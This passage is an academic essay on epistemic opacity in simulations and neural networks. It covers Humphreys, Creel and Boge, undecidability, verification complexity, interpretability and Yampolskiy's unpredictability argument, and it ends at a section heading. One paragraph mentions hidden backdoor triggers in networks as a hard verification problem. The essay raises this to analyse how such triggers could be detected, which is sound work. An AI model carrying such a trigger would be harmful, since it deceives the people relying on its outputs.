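The team had also published no specification of what the program was supposed to do, no design documents, no test plan and no maintenance manual. Such documents may have existed, since no law or institution required the team to release them. The published code was not identical to the version used to produce the tables in Report 9, the team's most influential paper. Stephen Eglen ran the published code and reproduced the results in some of those tables. This does not show that the code is correct, as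 he said himself, since both versions could contain the same mistake.

### Classifying opacity by its cause

The case also tests two well-known classifications. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) names three causes of opacity in machine learning. Companies or governments may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the skill to read code, or the algorithm may work on too large a scale for even a skilled reader with full access to follow. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* regards opacity from scale as a variant of Humphreys' concept and stresses that the right policy depends on the cause. Publishing the code helps against secrecy and teaching people to program helps against lack of skill, but neither helps much with scale.

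Andreas Kaminski, Michael Resch and Uwe Küster (2018) divide opacity into social, technical and mathematical. Roughly, a scientist faces social opacity when she relies on other people's work, technical opacity when she relies on devices whose workings she does not know, and mathematical opacity when she cannot follow the mathematics. According to Beisbart, they argue that only mathematical opacity is peculiar to simulations. Of the three kinds, mathematical opacity is closest to Burrell's opacity from scale. Social opacity differs from secrecy, because a colleague may be glad to explain her part of a program to someone who would need years of training to follow the explanation.

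The Imperial simulator had some opacity of nearly every kind on both lists. Outsiders lacked the specification, ministers could not be expected to read the code, and the team relied on library functions written by others. The old code in the main file is harder to classify. It was public, and its 10,000 statements were not too many for a skilled programmer to read, but a reader might not know why the original developer wrote it this way. This kind of opacity has no obvious place on Burrell's list. It is closest to social opacity, but it differs from ordinary dependence on colleagues because there may be nobody left to ask.

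### Opacity without a limited agent

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts attribute opacity to the agent's lack of skill, failure to follow good practice or, in Humphreys' case, natural limits on what she can know. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has nothing to do with such limits. He calls opacity agent-neutral if it does not arise from an agent's limits, and agent-independent if lifting those limits would not remove it.

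Humphreys defines opacity relative to an agent. Alvarado's claim is compatible with this definition if "agent-neutral" means only that features of the software can explain why it is opaque to someone. For example, a program with 100 branches is harder for the same tester to test than a program with ten, because of a difference between the programs. The claim, read this way, also allows opacity to be explained by the tester's limits, since a faster tester would get further with either program.

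A stronger claim is that some opacity is agent-independent. Symons and Alvarado's 2016 paper had already described essential opacity as a feature of the systems, in contrast to the contingent limits of researchers. Path complexity is an obvious candidate, but how much of an obstacle it is depends on the agent's speed. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ paths a second would get through 2¹⁰⁰ of them in about 40,000 years, and Boge and Grünke's Laplacean demon could be faster still. A program with 1,000 independent branches has about 10³⁰¹ paths, too many for any physically possible machine to test. Even this is a limit of agents, though one that all physical agents share.

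Lost information is a better example for Alvarado. Suppose nobody had kept the version of the Imperial code that produced the tables in Report 9, and nobody remembered how it differed from the published one. Many slightly different programs could have produced the same tables. Even an infinitely fast and skilled reader could not tell from the published material which one the team had used, so her ignorance would not come from a lack of ability.

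Humphreys' basic definition covers this case because it applies regardless of why an agent lacks the knowledge. The lost version is not essentially opaque, however, since someone could have kept a copy. Alvarado is therefore right that people's limits do not explain all opacity, but it still matters to whom a process is opaque, since the programmer who ran the lost version could have looked up every line of it at the time.

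## Knowing a process and predicting what it will do

Opacity concerns what someone knows about a process, and unpredictability concerns what they can foresee of its results. Neither implies the other. A programmer who can look up every line of an epidemic simulator may have no idea how many deaths it will report for a new set of school closures, while a minister who has never seen the code may guess the figure quite well after watching fifty earlier runs.

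### A rule that anyone can check

One simple process repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943. Ecologists use rules of this form as simple models of animal populations, with x as a share of the largest possible population. Each step takes one subtraction and two multiplications, so the student who checked the pendulum run could check 23 steps in under half an hour.

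Suppose she measures the population as 0.3 when it is really 0.3000001. After ten steps, the calculations from these two values still differ by no more than about 0.0001. After 23 steps, the first gives 0.86 and the second 0.07. The error doubles at each step on average, so after 23 steps it should be about 2²³ × 10⁻⁷, or 0.84, which is most of the range of x. To forecast the hundredth step, she would need a starting value correct to more than thirty decimal places. Rounding errors grow in the same way. If she rounds every result to seven places, the last line of her calculation may be worthless as a forecast even though each line follows correctly from the one before.

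A formula doesn't help her either. If θ is the angle for which sin²θ equals the starting value, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). The formula skips the intermediate steps, but it multiplies any error in θ by 2ⁿ.

Whether the population's exact size is a relevant element of the process depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to forecast the population, the size is relevant, and she does not know it. But then anything a forecast requires is relevant, and every process that nobody can forecast is opaque by definition. If the purpose is to check the calculation, she knows all the relevant elements and still cannot forecast the population. Humphreys had checking in mind when he called simulations opaque.

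The opposite case, predicting what a process will do without knowing how it works, is more familiar. Most people who wear a quartz watch could not explain how a vibrating crystal drives the display, but they know the watch will show four o'clock an hour after it shows three. Even an essentially opaque process can be predictable. For example, the exact solution for the pendulum gives the result of the billion-step run.

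Knowing how a process works can still improve predictions. The watch's owner relies on its past record, and she can't predict from that record what the watch will do at the bottom of a lake. Someone who knows the mechanism may be able to predict this.

### Patterns that appear only in the run

In John Conway's Game of Life, every cell of an endless grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. Some patterns are easy to predict. Three living cells in a row become a column of three and then a row again, so we can predict that they will be a row after a billion steps. A glider, which has five living cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

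The R pentomino also has five living cells, but it scatters debris and gliders across the grid and settles down only after 1,103 steps. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) writes that the only way to find out whether this pattern grows forever, as far as anyone knows, is to run the game. He calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's rules and outside conditions, such as its starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step.

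This definition, unlike Humphreys', does not mention an agent. Bedau writes that even a calculator with the powers Laplace imagined would have to simulate, though it would be much faster than we are. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's (2013) objection that a concept based on what one cannot derive can describe only our knowledge, not the world. Bedau could reply that whether a shorter derivation exists does not depend on whether anyone has found it.

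Weak emergence is therefore different from opacity. The R pentomino's final pattern fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Checking every cell of such a region at all 1,103 steps would take about 6.1 million checks, or seven months at one check per second for eight hours a day. A patient person could know the whole process, even if there is no shortcut to its result. The long pendulum run has far too many steps for a person to check, but there is a shortcut to its result.

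One can also predict how often something will happen without predicting any single case. Bedau says that most random starting patterns soon produce a glider, and that one can measure the proportion by running many of them. In his two examples, one pattern was producing a glider by step 26 and the other had produced none by step 115. In general, nobody can tell such patterns apart without running them.

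Stephen Wolfram makes a similar claim about effort with his idea of computational irreducibility. Roughly, a process is irreducible if the only way to learn its state at step n is to go through all the earlier steps. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) objects that this definition is too fragile, because a process should still count as irreducible if a calculation can reach the same state through slightly different steps without saving any real work.

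Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, which starts with one black cell in an endless row of white ones. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Working out the middle cell of row n directly takes about n² updates, or a million for row 1,000. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered a prize for settling whether a shortcut could find that cell with effort that grows more slowly than n. A paper on the rule's diagonal patterns, *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), gives no lower limit on the effort needed.

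*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a more robust definition of irreducibility and proves that if a process meets this definition, no computation can reach its nth state faster than simulation does. The theorem does not show that any particular process is irreducible. The claim that Rule 30 has no shortcut is still a conjecture, as is Bedau's claim about the R pentomino, because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists.

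### Questions that no program can always answer

Other limits on prediction have been proved. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as supposed.

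The same limit holds for the Game of Life. Conway proved that arrangements of gliders can form the logic gates of a universal computer. Bedau points out that no algorithm can therefore determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This does not make any particular pattern unpredictable. Running the R pentomino, for example, showed that it settles after 1,103 steps.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends Turing's result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever print a zero. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program that prints nothing halts, one could add an instruction at the end to print a zero and use the algorithm to check whether the zero will ever appear.

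Both proofs rely on programs that may run forever. A network that classifies images always stops, because it performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions on each input. On a digital computer, it also has only finitely many possible inputs. For example, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey. A program that tried them all could in principle be used to answer any question about the network's outputs, but it would take far too long to run.

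Many questions about a network are decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers them correctly, even if the inputs can be any real numbers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows this for networks made of straight-line pieces and for properties stated with linear comparisons and phrases such as "for every input". These questions belong to the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that algorithms can solve in principle, though perhaps very slowly.

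A language model is a harder case because it feeds each piece of text it produces back into the network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes networks only four units wide that are Turing complete when run repeatedly, meaning they can carry out any computation. No algorithm can tell whether every such system with unlimited time and memory will stop. If an operator limits the length of the text, the question is decidable again.

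### Hard questions about finite networks

For a network that always stops, the practical question is how much computation it takes to answer a question about its behavior. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers networks of ReLU (rectified linear) units, which replace negative sums with zero, and shows that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

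The proof, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes, starts from an NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false values meets a whole list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "a or b or c". A simple construction shows how a network can represent this. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

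ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

gives 1 if a, b and c are all false, and 0 otherwise. For "not b", one puts 1 − b in place of b. The network has one such unit for each condition and adds up their outputs, so the total is zero exactly when the values meet every condition. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, it also adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether such a network can output zero could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

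Most computer scientists expect that NP-complete problems have no fast general method, but nobody has proved it. This open question is known as P versus NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of a related conjecture in algebra in November 2026. Even if these proofs are correct, they do not settle P versus NP.

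Katz and colleagues also tested their method on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Since a unit either passes on its sum or gives zero, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations in the worst case. But their program could ignore many of the units and tried out states for others only when necessary. It proved, for instance, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as ones with 10 to 20 hidden units.

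NP-completeness is a worst-case result about an endless family of ever larger cases, so a particular network could still be easy to verify. The 45 successes do not show that a much larger network would be easy, either. To find out whether a network can be verified, one has to try it or find some feature of the network that makes the work manageable. Some tools save time by approximating the network, but they may then fail to confirm a property that it has.

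The aircraft networks also show that opacity and unpredictability are different. Each has about 13,000 weights, so a person checking one multiplication a minute could follow a single run in about a month of eight-hour days. Verification is hard because of the number of possible inputs, not the length of a run. Conversely, Katz and colleagues considered large networks incomprehensible to humans, but could still prove what these networks would do in certain situations.

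Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks compute by looking for circuits, groups of units inside a network that account for some of its behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find such circuits. They found that, for simple layered networks, the difficulty depends heavily on exactly what researchers want to find.

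| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that alone gives the network's output for one input | NP-complete |
| Find one that does so for every input | Complete for a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Find a limited number of units whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
| Find a circuit of any size for one input, and one unit it cannot do without | Fast method known |
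| Find units that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another | Fast method known |

The fourth task is much easier than the first. Suppose one removes the units of a 1,000-unit network one at a time until the output changes. The units left just before the change form a circuit that gives the right output, and that circuit needs the last unit removed. This takes at most 1,000 removals, whereas the network has about 10³⁰¹ possible groups of units. But the circuit may contain hundreds of units that contribute nothing, so it may explain very little.

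Adolfi and colleagues found that the first task is hard in general, even for networks with few layers, and that several standard kinds of approximation do not make it easier. They grant that trained networks might have structure that makes the task easier, but think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often find circuits that do not match the network's behaviour outside the original tests. This evidence is suggestive at best, since one method can fail on a problem that another would solve easily. Later work such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

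Some safety questions are probably harder than ordinary verification. A network may contain a hidden trigger, such as a small sticker that makes it misread almost any road sign. Ruling this out requires considering how each possible sticker would affect many images. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* argues that a fixed number of ordinary verification checks cannot replace this search.

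### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that humans cannot predict an AI system smarter than they are. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions such a system will take, even if we know its final goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

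This argument works for a person who has to predict every decision in time and without help. If a chess player could foresee every move of a program that always beats her, she could play those moves herself and would be just as good. But she can foresee some of its moves, such as the only legal way out of check. She can also foresee all of them by running a copy of the program, if it makes no random choices. This does not make her a better player without the copy, so someone who uses a computer can predict the program's decisions without being as smart as the program. The copy would also need the same inputs as the original, which is easy to arrange in chess but not for a system that deals with the outside world.

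Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem and to computational irreducibility. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, intelligent or not, but leaves open whether one exists for a particular program. Yampolskiy describes irreducibility as an established result that complex behaviour can be predicted only by running the program, but for systems like Rule 30 this is a conjecture. Even where it is true, one can run a copy first to predict the behaviour. He himself quotes Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some irreducible systems are predictable when one ignores the small-scale details.

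He similarly concedes that we can often predict an AI system's overall results without knowing its intermediate steps. For example, the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know which moves their programs would make, but they could predict that the programs would try to win. He still concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible.

That does not follow, because one can prove that a system will never do a certain thing without predicting what it will do instead. Katz and colleagues proved that their networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course, without having to predict which warning the networks would give. But their networks were tiny, and the property was easy to state in numbers. Nobody has a comparable definition of safe behaviour for an advanced AI system, let alone a proof that one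 satisfies it. This is a serious practical difficulty, but Yampolskiy's argument does not show that it is insurmountable.

The argument also does not show that advanced AI must be unexplainable. Yampolskiy himself says that unpredictability is related to unexplainability and incomprehensibility but different from them, and his later paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats both the proof and this remark. Chess commentators often explain a move they did not expect by following the game a few moves further and seeing which threat it prevented. Showing that people could never explain an AI system's decisions would require a separate argument about what they can find out after the decision.

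## What is unknown in a trained neural network

The developers of a trained neural network can look up nearly everything that went into an answer it has given. They chose the architecture (the number of units and the connections between them), the training procedure and the training data, and they can print every weight. A post in Communications of the ACM therefore calls deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, a "number-crunching white box". According to the post, we know exactly how it works but cannot force the results into our familiar concepts. Most of the philosophical dispute is about how much this inability matters.

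### A network in which every number has a role

In a very small network, the results fit familiar concepts. One example is a staircase light with a switch at each end that is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation logicians call exclusive or. A unit in such a network might output 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

A single unit of this kind cannot compute whether the light is on. It would have to output 1 when only one switch is up, so each weight would have to be larger than the threshold, and 0 when both switches are down, so the threshold could not be negative. But then the sum of the weights would exceed the threshold, and the unit would wrongly output 1 when both switches are up.

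Three units are enough. With x₁ and x₂ for the switches, 1 for up and 0 for down, they are:

A = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5

B = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5

Output = 1 if A − B > 0.5

| x₁ | x₂ | A (at least one is up) | B (both are up) | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network has nine numbers, six weights and three thresholds, and one can say what each of them does. For instance, the threshold of 1.5 means that B gives 1 only when both switches are up, and the weight of −1 on B then cancels A's contribution. Raising that threshold to 2.5 would prevent B from ever giving 1, so the network's output would be "on" whenever at least one switch is up.

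A network with different numbers could give the same four right answers. It could have one unit that gives 1 when only the first switch is up (x₁ − x₂ > 0.5), another that gives 1 when only the second is up (x₂ − x₁ > 0.5), and an output that gives 1 if either unit does. Anyone can tell the two networks apart in a minute from their weights, but not from their answers alone.

The numbers also do not determine what the network represents. If x₁ and x₂ are binary digits instead of switches, the same three units form a half-adder, with B as the digit to carry and the output as the digit to write down. People can read the network as a light or an adder because they decided beforehand what the inputs and the output stand for.

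### The same knowledge of a large model

The developers of an open-weight language model let anyone download its weights. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters by the company's count, nearly all of them weights. Each weight is as easy to look up as the nine numbers above, although reading them all out at one per second would take about 21,000 years. The files show which layer and connection each weight belongs to, but they contain no label like "both are up".

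Whether the model is opaque to someone who has the files depends on which elements are relevant. Suppose they are the arithmetic steps. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters to produce each word or part of a word. A person who checked one multiplication a second during working hours would need nearly 150 careers to check the calculation for a single word or part of a word. Each multiplication is easy to check, so the model is opaque in the same way as a long simulation, and Humphreys' argument applies unchanged.

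If the relevant elements are instead the rules the model has learned, a person could know every weight and every step and still not know those rules. Zednik argues for this reading. He points out that many networks learn abstract categories that do not map neatly onto individual weights, and that these categories explain a network's behaviour better than the weights do. For him, an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. He adds that the agent must also know the element, but he cannot mean this, because then nobody could fail to know a relevant element and nothing would be opaque.

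This reading takes the definition further than Humphreys' examples do. "One or the other but not both" describes what the steps achieve together for every input, and is not an additional step between the units. Anyone who knows the steps of a network with nine numbers and four possible inputs can work out such a description, but nobody can do so for a network with 671 billion numbers. It is therefore possible to know the steps of a large network without knowing the rule they carry out together.

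### Creel's three levels

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three forms of transparency, which together accommodate both kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. For the staircase light, these are knowledge of the rule "one or the other but not both", of the division of work between A and B, and of what happened last night when both switches were up.

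Creel's examples show that people can have one form of transparency without another. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same cosmological model with two standard software packages and found coding errors by comparing the results. Cosmologists knew what the packages were supposed to calculate but had not noticed that the code did something slightly different. People can also lack knowledge of the run even if the code is correct. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

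A machine-learning system has two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that results from it. Creel concludes that developers of neural networks know the training algorithm but lack functional transparency for the learned one. In a fairly small network, they could trace how each of its thousands of units responds to a new photograph and so predict the network's classification. They would still not know why the classification succeeds or how much each unit contributed.

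She thinks functional opacity can also arise in programs that people wrote line by line. A climate model, for example, may appear to follow a tidy algorithm, but its kludges can change what the algorithm is.

Creel claims that each form of transparency can occur without the others. This is doubtful for structural transparency as she defines it, because one cannot know how code realises an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is. When she discusses networks, she uses a weaker sense, in which being able to trace the units' responses is enough. Developers have structural transparency without functional transparency only in this weaker sense.

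Creel also objects that following a computation from one input to one output does not make a system transparent. If it did, a program would count as transparent even if the only path anyone could follow led straight to an error message. This is a good reason not to conclude that a network is transparent just because someone has traced one photograph through it. The objection is weaker against Humphreys, because his definition concerns a process, such as a single run, while Creel is asking about everything the program might do. Her question is closer to that of people who complain that a network is a black box, since they usually want to know about the next photograph as well.

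### How a network learns and what it learns

Someone might know a network's algorithm and still not know what the network responds to in the world. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarizes a distinction Boge has proposed between how a deep network learns and what it learns. The "how" is the way training changes the weights in response to the data. Boge thinks this is too complex for people to follow, and that it is the same sort of opacity as in simulations. The "what" is the set of features in the data that the trained network relies on, and here he sees a new sort of opacity.

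His main examples come from particle physics. Baldi and colleagues (2014) trained networks to pick out the rare collisions of interest in simulated data. The data included low-level features, such as the momentum of a particle's track, and high-level features that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. Older methods did much worse without the high-level features, but the deep networks did almost as well without them. The team concluded that the networks had learned the same information on their own.

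In *What is the Machine Learning?* (2018), Chang and colleagues found out which information a network was using, without interpreting any of its weights. They reweighted simulated data until one quantity had the same flat distribution for every type of collision and could no longer help to tell them apart, then measured how much worse the network did. In one version of the test, removing the mass was enough to make the network unable to tell collisions apart. In another, it could still distinguish some collisions until the physicists also removed a quantity connected with the particles' angles.

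Other researchers have studied how networks learn without examining what they learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct answer during training. Their data were points on a sphere, which could have stood for anything. The layers first gained information about the answer, then lost unneeded information about the input. Later work found that this pattern depends heavily on the activation function, the rule each unit applies to the sum of its weighted inputs, so it may not hold for networks in general.

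The two dimensions are independent for human investigators, who can make progress on one without the other, and this is enough to make the distinction useful. Boge infers their independence from the fact that researchers can address each with variables that do not occur in the study of the other, but this does not quite follow. Researchers can measure the temperature of a gas and the speeds of its molecules separately, even though the speeds determine the temperature. Similarly, the weights and the data together determine which features a network relies on. Boge and Grünke's Laplacean demon, which could follow every calculation, would have enough information to work out the "what" from the "how".

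Søgaard (2023) divides the open questions differently, into why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and why training gave the weights their values. A patient who wants to know why a network classified her scan as cancerous is asking the first question. If the answer is that the network reacted to a mark the scanner left on the image, she has also learned something about Boge's "what".

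The physicists in the 2018 study could remove the mass from the data only because they had thought of it. Boge expects the real difficulty to come when a network succeeds using a pattern that nobody has a concept for. Physicists have tested networks that learn to pick out unusual events without labelled examples. If such a network found traces of an unknown kind of particle, physicists might have no known quantity to remove and could make a discovery without understanding it. Boge's examples are benchmark tests with known answers, so they show only how this could happen.

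### Representations that no person designed

Humphreys later described the opacity of networks as "representational opacity". *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (Alvarado and Humphreys 2017), a paper on the economic and cultural role of big data, had introduced the term. (This is Rafael Alvarado, not the Alvarado who wrote about agent-neutral opacity.) A network is representationally opaque when its internal states do not correspond to concepts that humans can interpret.

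According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Humphreys applied this idea to neural networks in texts from 2020 and 2021. He argued that people build the hardware and choose the architecture, but the computer constructs the details of the internal representations. The paper gives an example from psychiatry. Traditionally, a psychiatrist helps to choose features that matter in her field, such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer, and someone calculates them from a scan before training begins. A network can instead derive its own features from the pixels. Unlike the psychiatrist's features, which had a name and a justification from the start, these have neither.

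Humphreys called such representations implicit and distributed. To see what this means, one can add two units between A and B and the output of the staircase network. These units pass on weighted sums without applying a threshold:

P = A + 2B

Q = 2A − B

The output is now 0.6Q − 0.2P. When exactly one switch is up, P is 1 and Q is 2, and the output is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. When both are up, P is 3 and Q is 1, and the output is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The answers are still right, but neither P nor Q stands for "both are up" in the way B did. That information is spread over the two units, and one has to calculate (2P − Q)/5 to recover it. This is easy for someone who knows how the units were mixed, but nobody has that knowledge for a trained network, which may mix thousands of features in thousands of units.

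The paper also reports a less convincing remark by Humphreys, that we do not know the relevant details of the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Programmers know this algorithm, so his remark holds only if he meant that nobody knows the combined effect of the updates.

It is also disputed whether a network contains any representations that could be opaque. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes the worry that single units tend to respond to strange combinations of features, and that some weights may have no meaning. Boge goes further and thinks that models are tools that conscious agents use, and that talk of a network's internal model is only a metaphor. When a reviewer objected that certain units in image networks respond to edges or colours, he replied that interpreting a network can suggest a new model to people, but that the model is then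 theirs.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "representation". *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes a relational sense, in which one thing stands for another, from a functional sense that applies to patterns of activity in networks and brains. In something like the functional sense, unit B represents that both switches are up, because it is active exactly when both are up and the output depends on it. Whether B also stands for the switches is a separate question, because, as the half-adder example shows, the same unit can equally well be about binary digits.

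Humphreys' kind of opacity presupposes that the weights have a content that people fail to read. If they have none, the network is not opaque in this sense. People can still be ignorant of Boge's "what", because a network's success can depend on the mass of a particle even if nothing inside the network represents mass. They can also be ignorant of the algorithm Creel describes. Humphreys, Boge and Creel agree that printing the weights does not tell people what they want to know about a network.

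### One loan system and the people around it

People want to know different things, however, and Zednik's account centres on this. He sorts the questions people ask about the bank's loan-risk system using the levels of explanation that David Marr distinguished in the study of vision.

| Person | What she needs to know | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Teller | That dates of birth go in with the year first | What the system does |
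| Loan officer | That an output of 0.794 means a high risk | Why it does it |
| Applicant | Which factors, such as a low income, led to a refusal | Why it does it |
| Auditor | Whether the system connects a foreign birthplace with high risk | Why it does it |
| Developer | Which internal categories lead from the data to the estimate | How it does it |
| Hardware engineer | Which components carry out which part | Where it does it |

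Zednik uses "why" to mean the connection between the system's behaviour and the world. He retells the story, probably untrue, of a network trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks in the photographs stood in sunshine and all the enemy ones under clouds, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. A complete list of its inputs and outputs would have shown no errors. To answer the "why" question, someone had to examine the photographs rather than the weights and notice the sky.

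Zednik imagines that the loan system has formed a category that roughly matches "foolhardy", which it applies to people who once fell for a fraudulent investment. A developer who wants to change how the system treats such people would have to look inside the system for this category, and a list of weights would not help her much. An applicant may not need to know about the category, because she can contest a refusal if she knows that it was due to her income, however the system represents income internally.

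So one system can be transparent to the loan officer and opaque to the developer who built it. According to Facchini and Termine, the received view in technical research is instead that opacity is an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems and comes from their inner complexity. This view explains the developer's difficulty quite well but not the teller's, because the teller would have the same trouble with a very simple program.

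The teller's case also shows a weakness in Zednik's account. Her ignorance ends as soon as a colleague tells her the date format, and hardly anyone would call the system a black box because she didn't know it. We need the distinction between contingent and essential opacity to separate her case from that of the developer, who has access to the whole system and still cannot find the category.

The roles are also less separate than they appear in the table. If the bank tells the applicant that her income was decisive, someone has to check whether this is true. An auditor can enter the same application with a higher income and see whether the estimate changes, without looking inside the system. But each test covers only one application, so the auditor needs a great many tests, or some of the developer's knowledge, to say how the system treats income in general.

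### Whether networks differ from simulations

Most of this may be familiar to a climate modeller, who also works with a program that gives useful results for reasons she cannot fully trace. According to the post on Crooked Timber, human minds are also often opaque to each other in Humphreys' sense, and we cannot access many processes in our own brains, although we can observe their inputs and outputs. If opacity is this common, writers who treat it as distinctive of neural networks are exaggerating.

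*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* has the best evidence for this view. It treats the opacity of networks as an extension of the opacity of simulations and describes a serious case that involves no machine learning. In 2022, astronomers using the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes, published an image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. To interpret the image, they simulated hot gas around a black hole and compared the simulations with eleven facts drawn from observations. None of their standard models agreed with all eleven, though two agreed with the nine that don't concern how the source varies over time. Six experimental models passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran the simulation for longer.

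The astronomers could not tell whether the models left out some of the physics, one of the eleven facts rested on a bad measurement, or the numerical method was at fault. The paper counts the models as opaque for this reason, much as Lenhard and Winsberg had called climate models impenetrable. In this sense, a simulation can be opaque even when physicists chose every equation in it.

Machine learning can even be the less opaque part of a calculation. The PRIMO method produced a sharper image of another black hole, M87*, from existing data. Its learning technique does not use a deep network, and people do not generally regard the technique as opaque. But PRIMO learned from the same kind of simulations as those for Sagittarius A*, and the paper concludes that it inherits their opacity.

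However, according to the same paper, simulations of this kind work well for M87*, where a clear class of models reproduces the observations. The computations are about as long and complex in both cases, so something else must make the models of Sagittarius A* opaque. The astronomers are testing the models and their picture of the source at the same time, and cannot tell which is at fault, which is Duhem's problem again. This gap in their knowledge differs from the one Humphreys described, and it could also arise for a model solved with pencil and paper.

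The comparison comes out differently depending on the element one asks about.

| Element | Large simulation | Large trained network |
|---|---|---|
| A single calculation | Easy to check | Easy to check |
| All the calculations in a run | Too many to check | Too many to check |
| Where the numbers in the program come from | Theory, measurement and adjustment by hand | Mostly training |
| What an internal quantity stands for | Usually known, such as the temperature at one point of the grid | Usually unknown |
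| Which part is responsible for a good or bad result | Often unknown | Often unknown |

The critics are right about most of these rows. In large simulations, too, nobody can follow the billions of steps or say which part caused a mistake. Networks differ in how their internal quantities get their meaning. Modellers derive a simulation's program from a description of the storm or the gas, so its variables have names before the first run. Developers of a network start from a description of the data, and training determines what the internal quantities stand for.

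A quantity in a simulation may behave differently from the thing it is named after. For example, a global climate simulation of the 1950s was unstable until modellers made it keep the energy of motion constant, although they knew that real air loses some of it as heat. Conversely, every number in the staircase network has a clear role. Simulations and networks therefore differ in degree, and a heavily kludged simulation may be closer to a network than to the simulation of a cooling cup of coffee.

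Not knowing what the numbers in a trained network do makes its errors harder to trace. When the models of Sagittarius A* failed, the astronomers could list possible causes, such as how they had treated the electrons or their assumption that the disc of gas is not tilted against the black hole's spin. They then changed these assumptions one at a time. The developers of a language model that gives a wrong answer have billions of numbers they could change, but they can't make a similar list until someone has worked out what groups of those numbers do.

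## How much of a network interpretability research can make known

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what groups of a network's weights do. Their results are the best evidence on whether the opacity of networks is contingent or essential, but they can't settle the question for every kind of element. A large network performs too many multiplications for a person to check, whatever researchers discover about them. If people can learn the rules that a network acquired in training, however, then human nature doesn't prevent them from knowing those rules, and that part of the opacity is contingent.

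### A network that adds on a circle

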